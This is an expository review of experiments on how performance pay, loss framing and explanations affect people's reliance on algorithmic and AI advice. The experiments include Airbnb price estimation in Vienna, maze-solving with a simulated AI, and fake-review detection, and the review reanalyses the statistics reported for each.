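People with money at stake can also value an algorithm's advice too highly. In *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice*, Hanaki, Mao and colleagues (2026) asked participants to forecast the prices of ten real shares 30 days ahead, then let them buy advice before forecasting the same shares again. One group could buy an algorithm's forecasts, another the average forecast of professional analysts, and a third the average forecast of students.

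An exact forecast earned 20 points, minus one point for each percentage point of error. A point was worth 6 yen. Participants also received 10 points per share to cover the cost of advice, and named the most they would pay for it, from 0 to 10 points. For each share, the computer then drew a random price between 0.1 and 10 points. Participants whose limit was at least as high as the price got the advice and paid that price, and the others got no advice and paid nothing. Because the limit determined whether participants bought the advice but not how much they paid, they did best by stating what the advice was truly worth to them.

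With this scoring, advice is worth one point for each percentage point it takes off the error, at least for forecasts within 20 percent of the truth. Someone willing to pay up to 5 points would buy the advice for about half of the shares, at an average price of 2.55 points. They would lose money unless the advice reduced their error by more than 2.55 percentage points on average.

Participants offered the most for the algorithm's advice and relied on it as heavily as on the analysts', although in the first of two experiments it was the least accurate of the three. Their forecasts did not improve enough to cover what they paid. People in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments made the opposite mistake, perhaps partly because betting on the model meant giving up any say in the forecasts that counted. Participants in Osaka could buy the algorithm's advice and still make the final forecast. *Knowing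 About Knowing* also cites later work by Dietvorst and others in which people overcame their aversion to the algorithm once they could modify its answer.

Hanaki and colleagues suspected that an impressive description of the algorithm and too little feedback had inflated the offers. In a second experiment they varied the description and gave participants frequent, detailed feedback on the quality of the advice and on how much it had earned them after subtracting its cost. The fuller description did not significantly raise the offers, and participants kept overpaying despite the feedback. They adjusted their offers mainly to how much the advice had improved their forecasts, and gave too little weight to whether the improvement was worth the price.

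## Fixed pay, individual bonuses and tournaments in a price-estimation task

*Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Greiner, Grünwald et al., 2026) compared flat pay with two kinds of performance pay. The 1,489 participants estimated prices, two thirds of them with an algorithm's help. Performance pay made people rely on the algorithm more, whereas Arkes et al. and Ashton seemed to find the opposite. It did not clearly make people's final estimates more accurate.

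### Ten apartments in Vienna

Each participant estimated the nightly price of ten Airbnb apartments in Vienna after seeing a photo, a description, the average review scores and a map for each. One third gave a single estimate without help. The others gave a first estimate, saw the algorithm's estimate and then gave a final one, so the researchers could calculate the weight of advice.

The algorithm was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The researchers started with 11,567 real listings collected in June 2021 and dropped hotel rooms, shared rooms, hosts with fewer than five reviews, and prices below $30 or above $300. They trained the model on 80 percent of the remaining 5,426 listings. It used eight facts about each listing: the room type, the district, the numbers of bedrooms, beds, guests and reviews, the average rating, and whether the host had Airbnb's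 "superhost" badge. It did not use the photo or the host's description, so participants had some information that the algorithm lacked, unlike the people whose formula used the same grades they saw.

The three contracts were a fixed sum, an individual bonus that rose with accuracy, and a tournament. The experiment paired each contract with no help, the algorithm, or the same kind of algorithm with a different description, giving nine groups of 142 to 186 people. Participants were about 25 years old on average, and roughly half were Austrian.

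The algorithm was far better than the participants. Seeing its estimate lowered people's average error by about 18 points on the study's error measure for the first apartment, and by about 24 points for the last five. Greiner and colleagues also calculated how best to predict the true price from a person's first estimate and the algorithm's estimate together. For people who received the algorithm with its plain description, the result was roughly:

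predicted price = constant + 0.05 × person's first estimate + 0.85 × algorithm's estimate

The true price is on average 8.5 higher when the algorithm's estimate is 10 higher, but only 0.5 higher when the person's first estimate is 10 higher. Someone who mixed the two estimates in these proportions would give the algorithm a weight of 0.85/(0.85 + 0.05), or about 0.94. People's own estimates contained a little information that the algorithm's did not, perhaps from the photos.

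### Where the extra effort went

People on either kind of performance pay took about five seconds longer per apartment than people on flat pay. The difference was largest on the first apartment, at 15 seconds for the individual bonus and 13 for the tournament, and fell to three or four seconds per apartment on the last five.

People with advice spent nearly all of the extra time examining the apartments for their first estimate, before they saw the algorithm's. With the plain description, the bonus added about six seconds to the first estimate and less than one second to the final one, when people decided what to do with the advice. The tournament had much the same effect.

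On flat pay, people who knew they would see an algorithm's estimate spent about six seconds less on their first estimate than people who worked alone. Performance pay restored about five of those seconds. Requiring a first estimate before showing the advice therefore can't fully prevent people from saving effort, because they can make that estimate carelessly.

The extra seconds did little to improve first estimates. Among people with the plain algorithm, the error of the first estimate was 0.6 points lower with the bonus and 0.7 points higher with the tournament than with fixed pay, and neither difference was statistically significant. Performance pay also didn't make first estimates more useful as a supplement to the algorithm's. A few more seconds may not help much when pricing an apartment from a photo and a map, at least for people who don't set such prices professionally.

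### How far people moved towards the advice

The table shows how much more weight each group gave the advice than people on flat pay with the plain description did. Ten points equal 0.10 in the weight of advice.

| | First apartment | Apartments 2–5 | Apartments 6–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat pay, human expertise in the description | +8.9 | +3.9 | +5.2 |
| Individual bonus, plain description | +14.3 | +9.3 | +9.0 |
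| Individual bonus, human expertise in the description | +12.1 | +8.7 | +10.0 |
| Tournament, plain description | +4.5 | +5.7 | +7.0 |
| Tournament, human expertise in the description | +8.5 | +7.0 | +7.1 |

With the plain description, both contracts raised reliance, though the tournament's effect on the first apartment was small enough to be due to chance. On later apartments, the bonus raised reliance by about nine points and the tournament by six or seven. Without the usual cap on the weights, the effects were slightly larger, about 11 points for each contract.

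Nine points is a modest change. If someone first guesses 120, sees advice of 80 and gives it a weight of 0.40, their final estimate is 104. At a weight of 0.49, it is 100.4, which is still nearer to their own guess than to the algorithm's.

The change also appeared in participants' own reports. When asked afterwards how much they had used the algorithm, people on flat pay gave an average rating of about 47, and each kind of performance pay raised this by about eight points. Participants rated their use of the information in the listing much higher, at about 82, and performance pay did not change this. They relied most on the listing information even though, as they used it, it was the worst predictor of the price.

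### Why accuracy hardly changed

An early abstract by Greiner and colleagues reported that financial incentives improved performance with and without the algorithm. The summary of the later working paper, Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues (2024), mentions longer effort and more reliance but no gain in performance. In the published analysis, the extra reliance did not produce a statistically significant fall in the final error.

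This is partly because the expected gain in accuracy was small, even though the algorithm was much better than the participants. Among participants who saw advice, adopting it fully was associated with an error about 3.3 points lower than ignoring it. Nine extra points of weight would then lower the error by about 0.09 × 3.3, or 0.3 points. The standard errors on the effects of pay were half a point or more, so even an experiment this large could easily miss such a gain.

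Full adoption is worth only 3.3 points, whereas seeing the advice was worth about 24. People with wild first guesses probably moved furthest when they saw the advice, which may explain the difference. Someone who guesses 400 for a modest flat and then sees advice of 80 will correct most of the error under any contract, and a few such corrections can account for much of an average improvement. The people whom pay persuaded to move a little further may mostly have had reasonable first estimates, and so had less to gain.

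Greiner and colleagues suspected that differences between people were hiding a benefit of performance pay, and tested this by simulation. They first gave every member of a group that group's average weight of advice and recalculated the final estimates. The individual bonus then lowered the error by about 1.5 points, which was statistically significant, and the tournament lowered it by about 0.5, which was not. In another simulation, everyone started from their group's average first estimate but kept their own weight of advice. With the plain algorithm, the bonus then lowered the error by 0.3 points and the tournament had almost no effect. With the other description, the tournament reduced the error and the bonus did not. The researchers acknowledge that these results are inconsistent. If pay did improve accuracy with the plain algorithm, the improvement came from following the advice, not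 from better first estimates, and it was tiny compared with the benefit of having the algorithm.

Accuracy improved most clearly among people without advice. For apartments two to five, the tournament lowered their average error by about ten points compared with flat pay. Among people with the plain algorithm, the difference was close to zero. By the last five apartments, the tournament no longer had a significant effect even on people without advice.

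### An algorithm with human expertise

Some participants read that their advice came from a "human-centered" AI that combined the random forest with the expertise of five people who knew the Viennese housing and accommodation market and had substantial experience in pricing Airbnb apartments. This advice predicted the true prices about as well as the advice in the groups with the plain description, so any difference in reliance probably came from what people believed about the source.

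When pay was fixed, mentioning human expertise raised the weight people gave the advice by about nine points on the first apartment and about five points on the last five apartments. It added little or no weight when pay depended on performance. People with an individual bonus gave the advice almost the same weight under either description, and so did people in the tournament by the end.

The simplest explanation is that money and human expertise can each give people a reason to take the advice seriously, and a second reason adds little. People on flat pay may have no strong motive to find out how good an algorithm is, and "five experts" is an easy cue to its quality. People paid for accuracy have a motive to use good advice even without that cue. A ceiling on reliance can't explain the pattern, because the best weight on the advice was around 0.94 and no contract brought the average weight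 close to that.

A belief that the advice was more credible is an obvious candidate for the effect on flat pay, but the ratings support it only weakly. People on flat pay who read about the experts rated the algorithm's credibility about 0.3 points higher than those who read the plain description, from a baseline of about 6 out of 10, and this difference could be chance. They also enjoyed the task about 0.6 points more than people on flat pay who worked alone, a clearer difference. Perhaps they were a little more engaged with the advice without having formed a firm opinion of it. (Performance pay, by contrast, made the task less enjoyable for people working alone, by 0.6 points with the bonus and 0.9 with the tournament.)

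Greiner and colleagues followed this up with a survey of 1,516 people at an Austrian university. Respondents estimated the price of one apartment and then imagined receiving advice from the human-centered AI. Some read the original description, and others read one of five versions that explained how the experts and the algorithm worked together. For example, the experts' average forecast counted for half of the advice in one version and a fifth in another, while in a different version the experts adjusted the algorithm's prediction. The average credibility rating was between 6.1 and 6.2 out of 10 for every version.

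The researchers conclude that how human and machine judgment are combined matters little. They may be right, but many respondents barely absorbed the details. Only 36 percent of those who read that the algorithm adjusted the experts' predictions could identify that description on the next page. The ratings were just as similar among people who did remember, though some of these groups were small. The survey also had no version without human experts, so it can't show whether mentioning them makes advice more credible.

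### Why the result differs from the early experiments

The early abstract by Greiner and colleagues gives the usual explanation for the 1986 and 1990 results, that paid people wasted effort instead of relying on the aid. The Vienna data support only the claim about wasted effort. Performance pay made people work longer on first estimates that got little or no better, but the same people then gave more weight to the algorithm. Wasted effort therefore does not have to reduce reliance on the aid.

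One likely reason is that participants in Vienna had to give their own estimate before they saw the advice, so they could put extra effort into that estimate. Once the algorithm's estimate appeared, they only had to decide how far to move towards it. Students predicting honours with a formula at hand could put extra effort only into finding reasons to depart from it.

The answers also took a different form. A prediction of honours either agrees with the formula or contradicts it, so a person who wants to use their own judgment at all must sometimes reject the formula outright. A price estimate can fall between the person's own figure and the algorithm's. Someone in Vienna could therefore still trust their own judgment of apartments while moving nine points further towards the algorithm, which would count as greater reliance.

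Overconfidence, the other possible reason for paid people to refuse a good aid, is harder to reconcile with these results. Greiner and colleagues classed 641 of the 989 people who received advice as overconfident. With the plain description, the individual bonus raised the weight this group gave to the advice by eight points. It raised the weight the rest gave by 15 points, though the difference between the groups could be due to chance. People answered the questionnaire used to measure overconfidence after the task, so the contracts might have influenced who was classed as overconfident. People can also overrate their own estimates without thinking them better than those of an algorithm trained on thousands of listings. Still, these results don't suggest that money turned overconfident people against the aid.

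The bonus raised reliance among both inexperienced and experienced people. The increase was larger among people with little Airbnb experience than among those with more (14 points against 8), which might suggest that novices were looking for help. But it was also larger among people familiar with this kind of task than among those who weren't (13 against 6).

A tournament gives people a reason to differ from their competitors, and the Vienna results show a slight sign of this. On the first apartment, with the plain description, the individual bonus raised the weight of advice by about ten points more than the tournament did. The gap shrank to two points over the last five apartments. If participants did try to stand out, most soon stopped or found that their first estimates already set them apart enough. The tournament still produced more reliance than flat pay, so competition alone can't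 explain why Ashton's participants benefited less from their aid when there was a prize.

The two early experiments also had much smaller samples than the one in Vienna, so their estimates were probably less precise. With the plain description, the effects of pay in Vienna had standard errors of about 2.4 points of weight after the first apartment, small enough to clearly distinguish a nine-point difference from zero.

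The findings also conflict less than they first appear to, because the early evidence was mainly about accuracy. Ashton's prize improved ratings among people without the aid and had no clear effect, good or bad, on ratings by people with it. The Vienna tournament showed the same pattern for apartments two to five. The two experiments therefore roughly agree that competition improves accuracy less when people already have a good aid. The Vienna experiment also measured reliance directly, and reliance rose under the tournament. Greiner and colleagues varied only the pay and the help, so their data can't show which of the other differences matters most.

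### More reliance or better reliance

In Vienna, underreliance was the main problem. With flat pay and the plain algorithm, the baseline weight on the advice in the regressions was between 0.30 and 0.42, depending on the stage of the experiment. That baseline is for one apartment and one group of participants, and the weights for other apartments will have differed, but it is far below 0.94. Nearly any participant would have reduced their average error by moving further towards the advice every time.

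This makes it hard to tell better judgment from greater compliance. One person might study each apartment and defer to the algorithm when their own guess is shaky, while another simply decides to defer more. If the algorithm is nearly always closer to the truth, both will give it more weight and both will make better estimates. A researcher could tell them apart only on apartments where the algorithm was badly wrong and a person had some way to notice.

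The published regressions allow a rough test of whether performance pay made people more selective, so that they moved most when their first estimate was poor and least when it was good. If it did, they should have ended up with smaller errors than people on flat pay who moved equally far on average. With the weight of advice held constant, errors were about 0.3 points lower for people with the individual bonus and about 0.8 points lower for people in the tournament, but neither difference is statistically significant. The regressions therefore provide no good evidence that performance pay made people more selective, though a modest improvement could have gone undetected.

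The wild guesses suggest that people on flat pay were already somewhat selective. Someone who sees that their estimate is five times the algorithm's has good reason to think one of the two is far off, and will usually suspect their own. But a person who can tell when their own estimate is likely to be wrong may still be unable to tell when the algorithm's is.

The photos offered a chance to test that second skill. The algorithm would give similar estimates for two flats with the same number of beds, district and ratings, even if one had a terrace overlooking the rooftops and the other faced a wall. A participant who saw the terrace would have had a good reason to stay above the algorithm's estimate. Comparing the weight of advice on such flats with the weight on ordinary ones, under each contract, would show whether paid participants relied less on the advice when they had reason to. If they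 gave it nine points more weight on these flats too, the bonus would have moved their answers closer to the algorithm's mistakes.

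## One cent or fifty cents for each maze solved with an AI

Always moving closer to the algorithm was a good policy in Vienna, but it is much less useful when the aid makes about as many mistakes as the person using it. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) gave people such an aid and paid them either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct answer. People accepted fewer of the aid's mistakes when they could earn 50 cents. Researchers often cite this result as evidence that pay reduces overreliance.

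### Four exits and a simulated AI

Participants saw a maze with a starting point and four possible exits, and had to pick the true exit. The study with bonuses used only the hardest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares. An AI suggested one of the exits, and half of the 114 participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze.

The researchers simulated the AI and fixed its suggestions in advance, which let them control how often it was wrong. In most of their studies it was right 80 percent of the time, close to the 83.5 percent that people achieved alone in pilot tests with mazes of all sizes. Whenever the suggested exit was wrong, the highlighted route passed through a wall. People who saw the route could catch the mistake by following it, while the others had to search the maze themselves.

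Participants first practised with feedback, alone and then with the AI. They got no feedback after that, and the researchers never told them how accurate the AI was, because knowing this affects how much people trust it. Each participant did one block of mazes at 1 cent per correct answer and another at 50 cents, in random order. This works out to 16 mazes per person, with the AI wrong on four, presumably two at each rate. Eight correct answers would earn 8 cents at the lower rate and $4 at the higher rate. In the researchers' first three maze studies, $4 was the whole fee for 20 minutes' work.

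Vasconcelos and colleagues measured overreliance as the share of the AI's wrong suggestions that participants accepted. This measure is more informative with four exits to choose from than with a yes-or-no question, because someone who ignores the AI and guesses will agree with a wrong suggestion a quarter of the time instead of half.

### How much the money and the route mattered

Overreliance differed by an estimated 0.93 between the low and the high bonus (95 percent interval 0.41 to 1.46), and by an estimated 2.47 between people without and with the highlighted route (95 percent interval 1.72 to 3.36).

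These numbers are easy to mistake for percentage points, which would make both effects trivial. The paper doesn't name the unit, but it is almost certainly log-odds:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the chance that a person accepts a wrong suggestion. *When Do XAI Methods Work?* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the work, includes a second analysis of the first maze study that explicitly uses a logistic model. Its estimate for the highlighted route is 1.68, close to the 1.74 in the main analysis. Another interval in the 2023 paper runs up to 154, which is impossible for a difference in percentage points.

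The higher bonus lowered the log-odds of accepting a wrong suggestion by 0.93, which divided the odds by about 2.5. The highlighted route divided them by about 12. The change in percentage points depends on the starting rate. According to the logistic model, a typical participant in the first study, which paid a flat $4, accepted 67 percent of wrong suggestions on the hardest mazes without the route and 27 percent with it. The table starts from 67 percent and applies the two estimates from the bonus study.

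| Change | Estimate in log-odds | Wrong suggestions accepted, starting from 67% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cents instead of 1 cent | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) | 44% (32% to 57%) |
| Route highlighted | 2.47 (1.72 to 3.36) | 14% (6% to 26%) |

These conversions are rough, since people earning 1 cent per maze may not have started at exactly 67 percent, but they still show that money had a substantial effect. A fall from 67 to 44 percent means about half a mistake fewer per person over the two wrong suggestions in a block. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because the comparison rests on roughly 228 decisions at each rate.

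Making the AI's answer easy to check had a larger estimated effect than multiplying the bonus by 50. However, the highlighted route was an unusually good explanation because it showed everything a person needed to judge the answer and contained a visible error whenever the answer was wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that real AI systems don't provide such ideal explanations. A designer who can't offer a similar explanation may get less from explanations than from a bonus.

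The researchers estimated the two effects in separate models and used neither to test whether money worked better with the route or without it. That would have been useful to know, because a bonus that works only when checking is already easy can't replace a good explanation.

### Is it worth checking?

Vasconcelos and colleagues explain their results by proposing that people weigh effort against benefit. A person can accept the AI's suggestion, which takes almost no effort, or engage with the task by solving it alone or checking the suggestion. Engaging takes time and effort but makes a correct answer more likely. People choose whichever option seems more worthwhile, often without deliberately working it out. On this view, overreliance is partly a choice, and it should change when the time, effort or benefits involved change.

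The account resembles the accept-or-solve rule, except that people can also check the AI's answer, which may take much less effort than solving the task alone. Vasconcelos and colleagues don't give a formula for it, but a simple version would be that checking is worthwhile when

(gain in the chance of being right) × (value of a right answer) > effort of checking

Most of the other maze studies varied the right-hand side. The first, with 340 participants, varied the size of the maze. According to the logistic model, a typical participant without the highlighted route accepted less than 1 percent of wrong suggestions on a 10-by-10 grid, about 20 percent on a 25-by-25 grid and 67 percent on a 50-by-50 grid. The route clearly reduced overreliance only on the largest mazes. On the smallest, there was almost no overreliance to reduce, because people could see the answer for themselves.

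The researchers also made the explanation harder to use by replacing the highlighted line with written directions such as "left, up, right". People then had to trace the route step by step, and overreliance was about as high as with no explanation. In another version, the line turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion. Fifteen people are too few to show that overreliance would always disappear, but the result makes it hard to argue that people can't help following an AI.

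A final study tried to measure the value of effort in money. On 25-by-25 mazes, 76 people (in two groups) chose between a higher reward with only the AI's suggestion and a lower reward with an explanation as well. The analysis in the 2022 version implies that people gave up about 2.5 cents of a 10-cent reward for the highlighted route, but only about 0.7 cents for the written directions. These amounts may partly reflect a better chance of being right, so they don't measure effort alone.

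Still, it suggests why 1 cent and 50 cents might lead to different behaviour. Suppose the effort of checking a maze without the route is equivalent to losing 2.5 cents. At 1 cent per correct answer, the money can never justify that effort. At 50 cents, checking is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 5 percentage points. The largest mazes probably take more effort, but even if it were equivalent to losing 5 cents, a gain of just over 10 points would justify it.

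Participants benefited from more than money. People in the first study rejected nearly every wrong suggestion on the smallest mazes without being paid for it, and a typical participant rejected about a third of them on the largest. Some participants said they enjoyed the task, and Vasconcelos and colleagues count enjoyment as a benefit, along with professional or personal stakes. In *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Helena Vasconcelos said that bonuses might be impractical in real work but could stand in for other ways of making people care about the answer.

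The account fits the bonus result well, but the study has only indirect evidence that people checked more. Unlike the Vienna experiment, which reported how long people spent on apartments, its published analysis doesn't include the time spent on each maze at the two rates. People avoided more mistakes when paid 50 cents, so it is reasonable to infer that they worked harder.

### One cent is still a bonus

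The study compares a 1-cent bonus with a 50-cent bonus and has no group on flat pay. People may have treated one cent as nothing, in which case the result shows roughly what a 50-cent bonus adds to a flat fee. But a 1-cent offer might also have discouraged people who would otherwise have tried to do well for its own sake. Participants in the first study did the same kind of maze for a flat fee, but they were different people, and the researchers don't compare them with the bonus groups.

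Each person also experienced both rates. Vasconcelos and colleagues chose this design because people judge gains against a reference point, so 50 cents should feel generous next to 1 cent. This makes an effect easier to detect but may also enlarge it, because someone who has just earned 50 cents per maze may make less effort for 1 cent than someone who has only ever been offered 1 cent. Separate groups at each rate would show how much of the difference came from this contrast.

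Camerer and Hogarth found in their review that raising a small bonus affected performance less often than introducing one. The maze result is an exception if overreliance counts as performance.

### What happened to the good suggestions?

For the bonus study, Vasconcelos and colleagues report only how often people accepted wrong suggestions, which isn't enough to calculate discrimination.

Suppose that people earning 1 cent follow 95 percent of the correct suggestions and 67 percent of the wrong ones. At 50 cents they follow only 44 percent of the wrong ones, so overreliance falls by 23 points regardless of how many correct ones they follow. If they still follow 95 percent of the correct ones, their discrimination rises from 28 to 51 points. But if they become more suspicious of the AI in general and follow only 72 percent of the correct ones, discrimination stays at 28 points. In a block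 of eight mazes with two wrong suggestions, they would then get at most 5.4 right on average, down from as many as 6.4 at 1 cent.

General suspicion is probably not the main explanation, because someone who traces an open path from the start to an exit knows that this exit is right. Careful checking should therefore lead people to reject wrong suggestions and keep correct ones, apart from occasional tracing mistakes on a large grid. People who give up on a maze can still use the AI's suggestion, so checking can help even those who would do worse than the AI alone. The higher bonus therefore probably improved discrimination between correct and wrong suggestions, though the reported results can't confirm it.

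### Answers that effort cannot settle

In most of the tasks in the earlier experiments, people can't check whether an answer is right. However long they study a student's grades or an Airbnb listing, they can't be sure whether the student won honours or what the listing's price is. Money can make people work harder on such questions without giving them a way to recognise the aid's mistakes.

Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues (2024) studied difficulty of this sort in *Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance*. They asked 34 people to identify objects in noisy images, first alone and then with suggestions from an AI that was right 80 percent of the time. They recorded brain activity with scalp electrodes and used it to estimate how hard each image was for each person. People relied on the AI appropriately for images that took little mental work,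 but tended to rely on it too much for demanding ones. Heat maps showing which parts of the image had influenced the AI made no significant difference in either case. Unlike a maze route that passes through a wall, a heat map doesn't reveal whether the AI's answer is wrong. The experiment did not vary pay, so it can't show how a bonus would have affected reliance.

Explanations also reduced overreliance in another puzzle whose answers people can check. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected short texts. Overreliance was lowest with full explanations, higher with partial ones, and highest with none.

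Vasconcelos and colleagues' first experiments on the cost-benefit account did not support it, even though participants could check the answers. Before the maze studies, they preregistered two experiments with questions about Wikipedia passages, which were one paragraph long in the easier version and five in the harder one. They stopped both early because the expected effects of difficulty and explanations did not appear. Many participants wrote that they had skimmed or searched for key words, so the longer text probably added little work. This explanation is sensible, but the researchers arrived at it after seeing the results, and the mazes they used next suited their theory unusually well.

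The bonus study is therefore good evidence that money can reduce overreliance when people can check the answer and checking takes effort. The study leaves open whether the same would hold for high-stakes decisions or for questions without a clear answer. Later experiments gave mixed results. Haduong and Smith found that financial pressure could make reliance on advice either more or less appropriate, and a study with fact-checkers did not reproduce the benefit of an accuracy bonus.

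## Losing part of a bonus for each mistake in spotting fake reviews

People can't check whether a real guest wrote a hotel review the way they can check a path through a maze. Haduong and Smith tested whether money still improves reliance on AI in such a task. Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, judged whether a review was genuine or fake, saw an AI's prediction, and answered again. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them.

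One group received fixed pay, and the other lost 80 cents of a bonus for each mistake on a high-stakes review and 10 cents for each mistake on a low-stakes one. The analysis covers 85 people. Haduong and Smith rejected about three quarters of submissions, so the remaining workers may have been unusually conscientious and might have tried hard on fixed pay too.

### More changed answers but no more correct ones

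People on fixed pay changed 11.6 percent of their answers after seeing the AI's prediction, and people who could lose money changed 16.3 percent. On high-stakes reviews, the threat of losing money significantly raised RAIR, which measures how often people gave up a wrong answer for correct advice. On low-stakes reviews, it lowered RSR, which measures how often people kept a right answer when the advice was wrong. Haduong and Smith concluded that pressure makes reliance more appropriate.

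The accuracy figures don't support this. The two groups got 48 and 49 percent of the reviews right, about the same as tossing a coin. With only two possible answers, every change either corrects a mistake or creates one. The group under pressure made 4.7 more changes per 100 reviews, which would have raised accuracy by 4.7 points if all of them had been corrections. If the two groups started out equally accurate, the one-point difference means that the extra changes split roughly three to two between corrections and new mistakes, or the other way round. This looks much more like compliance than better discrimination.

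However, the experiment was too small to rule out an effect of pressure on accuracy. The standard error on the difference in accuracy was about two points, so pressure could have raised or lowered accuracy by up to four points without the researchers detecting it. High stakes may have helped and low stakes hurt, since RAIR rose significantly with high stakes and RSR fell significantly with low stakes. But these separate results don't establish that the two levels had different effects.

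### Counting people or counting decisions

One reported effect has a size of 0.023 and a p-value of 0.008. If the effect size is the share of variation that pay explains, a test on 85 people would give a p-value of about 0.17, and a p-value of 0.008 would require about 300 independent observations. If it is a standardised difference between two averages, a p-value of 0.008 would require more than 50,000. Either way, the test must have counted several decisions by the same person as separate observations.

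Counting each decision separately makes the p-value too small, because one person's decisions resemble each other. A worker who trusts computers may switch to the AI's answer on every review, and those switches would be counted as if they came from different workers.

The paper's appendix also reports regressions with one observation per person. Pay had no significant effect on RAIR, RSR or accuracy among the 85 people in these regressions, though they don't separate high stakes from low.

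Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022), in *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, avoided the problem by averaging each measure within each of their 493 participants. Participants predicted whether criminal defendants would be rearrested within three years, with help from a model that was right about 66 percent of the time. One group earned 36 cents for correctly predicting a rearrest and 18 cents for correctly predicting none. A second group had these rewards reversed, and a third earned 27 cents for either correct prediction.

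Unequal rewards should change people's answers. With p as the chance of re-arrest, someone in the first group earns more on average by predicting re-arrest whenever

36 × p > 18 × (1 − p)

which means whenever p is above one third. The model displayed its estimate of p. Someone who saw 40 percent would therefore have earned more by predicting re-arrest, even though the model's own yes-or-no prediction was "no re-arrest". Yet Fogliato and colleagues found no sign that unequal rewards changed how often people agreed with the model or switched to its answer. They acknowledge that they could have missed small effects. They did detect a drop in agreement from 76 to 66 percent among some of the people who had received feedback earlier in the session, so an effect of that size from the rewards would probably have shown up. All three groups earned money for accuracy, so the study can't show how performance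 pay compares with a fixed fee.

### Adding explanations

In their second experiment, Haduong and Smith gave 76 people an explanation along with the AI's prediction. Pay again had no significant effect on any of the three measures in an analysis that counted each person once. In a comparison of the two experiments, explanations changed each measure by only about 0.01.

In the analysis that combined all 161 people, the only significant result was that RSR was lower when people could lose money. On its face, this means that pressure increased overreliance, the opposite of the researchers' conclusion. But the average RSR in these regressions is below 0.10, which is impossible under the usual definition. An RSR of 0.07 would mean that people gave up 93 percent of their right answers when the AI was wrong. Since the AI was wrong on half the reviews and people were right about half the time, they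 would have changed about 23 percent of all answers in this way alone, which is more than they changed in total. The regressions must use some other scale, and it's hard to be sure even of the direction of the effect without knowing which one.

### A larger experiment with a different result

A later version of the paper, *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, reports a new experiment with 302 people. Each person judged 24 reviews, eight under each of three payment rules. Under the baseline rule, people earned a 50-cent bonus for each correct answer. Under payment pressure, they also lost 80 cents for each wrong answer. Under time pressure, they earned the 50 cents only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds.

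About a third of the participants saw only the AI's prediction. Another third also saw highlighted words that had influenced it, and the rest read a short justification written by ChatGPT. These justifications weren't the AI's real reasons, and ChatGPT could write one for either answer.

The penalty made the task a losing proposition for most people. To break even, a person had to be right 80/130 of the time, or about 62 percent, while people usually get about 55 percent of these reviews right without help. Someone who copied the AI would be right half the time and lose 15 cents per review on average, instead of gaining 25 cents under the baseline rule. (The researchers guaranteed everyone at least 20 dollars an hour, which may have made the threat less frightening.)

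Payment pressure had different effects depending on the explanation:

| Explanation | Switching to right advice (RAIR) | Keeping right answers against wrong advice (RSR) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Little change | Down 6% |
| Highlighted words | Up | No change |
| Written justification | Down 5% | Down 8% |

With written justifications, people under payment pressure became worse at both switching to right advice and resisting wrong advice, while with highlighted words they improved at one of the two. Haduong and Smith suggest that pressure made people more sceptical of justifications that sounded generic. That could explain why they switched to right advice less often, but scepticism should also have made them better at resisting wrong advice.

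Chance may be a better explanation. Under each payment rule, a person saw four reviews on which the AI was right and four on which it was wrong. Since people started out right about half the time, each person had about two chances to correct a mistake by switching when the AI was right, and about two to keep a right answer when it was wrong. With about 100 people per group, each measure rests on about 200 decisions under each rule. The difference between two such rates has a standard error of four or five percentage points, so if the changes in the table are in points, most are too small to interpret with confidence.

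Haduong and Smith nevertheless reversed their earlier conclusion. They report that payment pressure made reliance less appropriate, and they reject the hypothesis that pressure would improve it. In their statistical models, pressure was associated with lower RSR but had no clear effect on RAIR. They also say that payment pressure lowered accuracy, but the evidence for this is weak, since accuracy rose slightly without explanations and fell slightly with written justifications. Accuracy fell more clearly under time pressure. People rushed, using about 20 of the 30 seconds they had, and some said they had simply gone along with the AI.

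People took the penalty seriously, spending 40 percent longer on their first answer than under the baseline rule and 10 percent longer considering the AI's advice. As with the Vienna apartments, the extra time seems to have helped very little. Some participants looked for typos, others tried to "feel human emotions" in the text, and several admitted guessing.

If you can't tell genuine reviews from fake ones and have more to lose, it is sensible to try trusting the AI. Participants didn't know how accurate it was, and during practice they had seen it be right once and wrong once. The underlying program classified 86 percent of its test reviews correctly, but it was right only half the time in the experiment because the researchers chose the reviews to produce that rate. With an ordinary selection of reviews, people who followed the AI more often would have done better.

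### Why a loss may matter more than a missed gain

Losing 80 cents costs a person as much as failing to earn it, but loss aversion makes the loss feel worse. In *Casting out the devil with Beelzebub*, Bizer, Filiz and colleagues (2024) cite an analysis of 607 estimates in which losses weighed on average about twice as much as equal gains.

In the accept-or-solve rule, a loss that feels twice as large has the same effect as doubling the bonus. If solving a question takes effort worth 5 cents to a person and a right answer earns 50 cents, the person accepts an aid that is up to 10 percentage points less accurate than they are. If a mistake costs them 50 cents that they regard as their own, the loss feels as large as missing a $1 bonus, and they accept an aid that is at most 5 points less accurate. The threat of a loss should therefore make people think more for themselves, provided that thinking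 makes them more accurate than the aid.

The deduction also has to feel like a loss. People may not yet see a potential bonus on a screen as their own money, and they may write it off if they expect to lose it. Even paying the money in advance doesn't guarantee better work. In *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives*, Pierce, Rees-Jones and Blank (2025) randomly varied whether 294 car dealerships received sales bonuses in advance or afterwards. Dealerships paid in advance had to return the bonus if they missed their targets. Paying in advance seems to have had substantial negative effects, though the estimates were imprecise.

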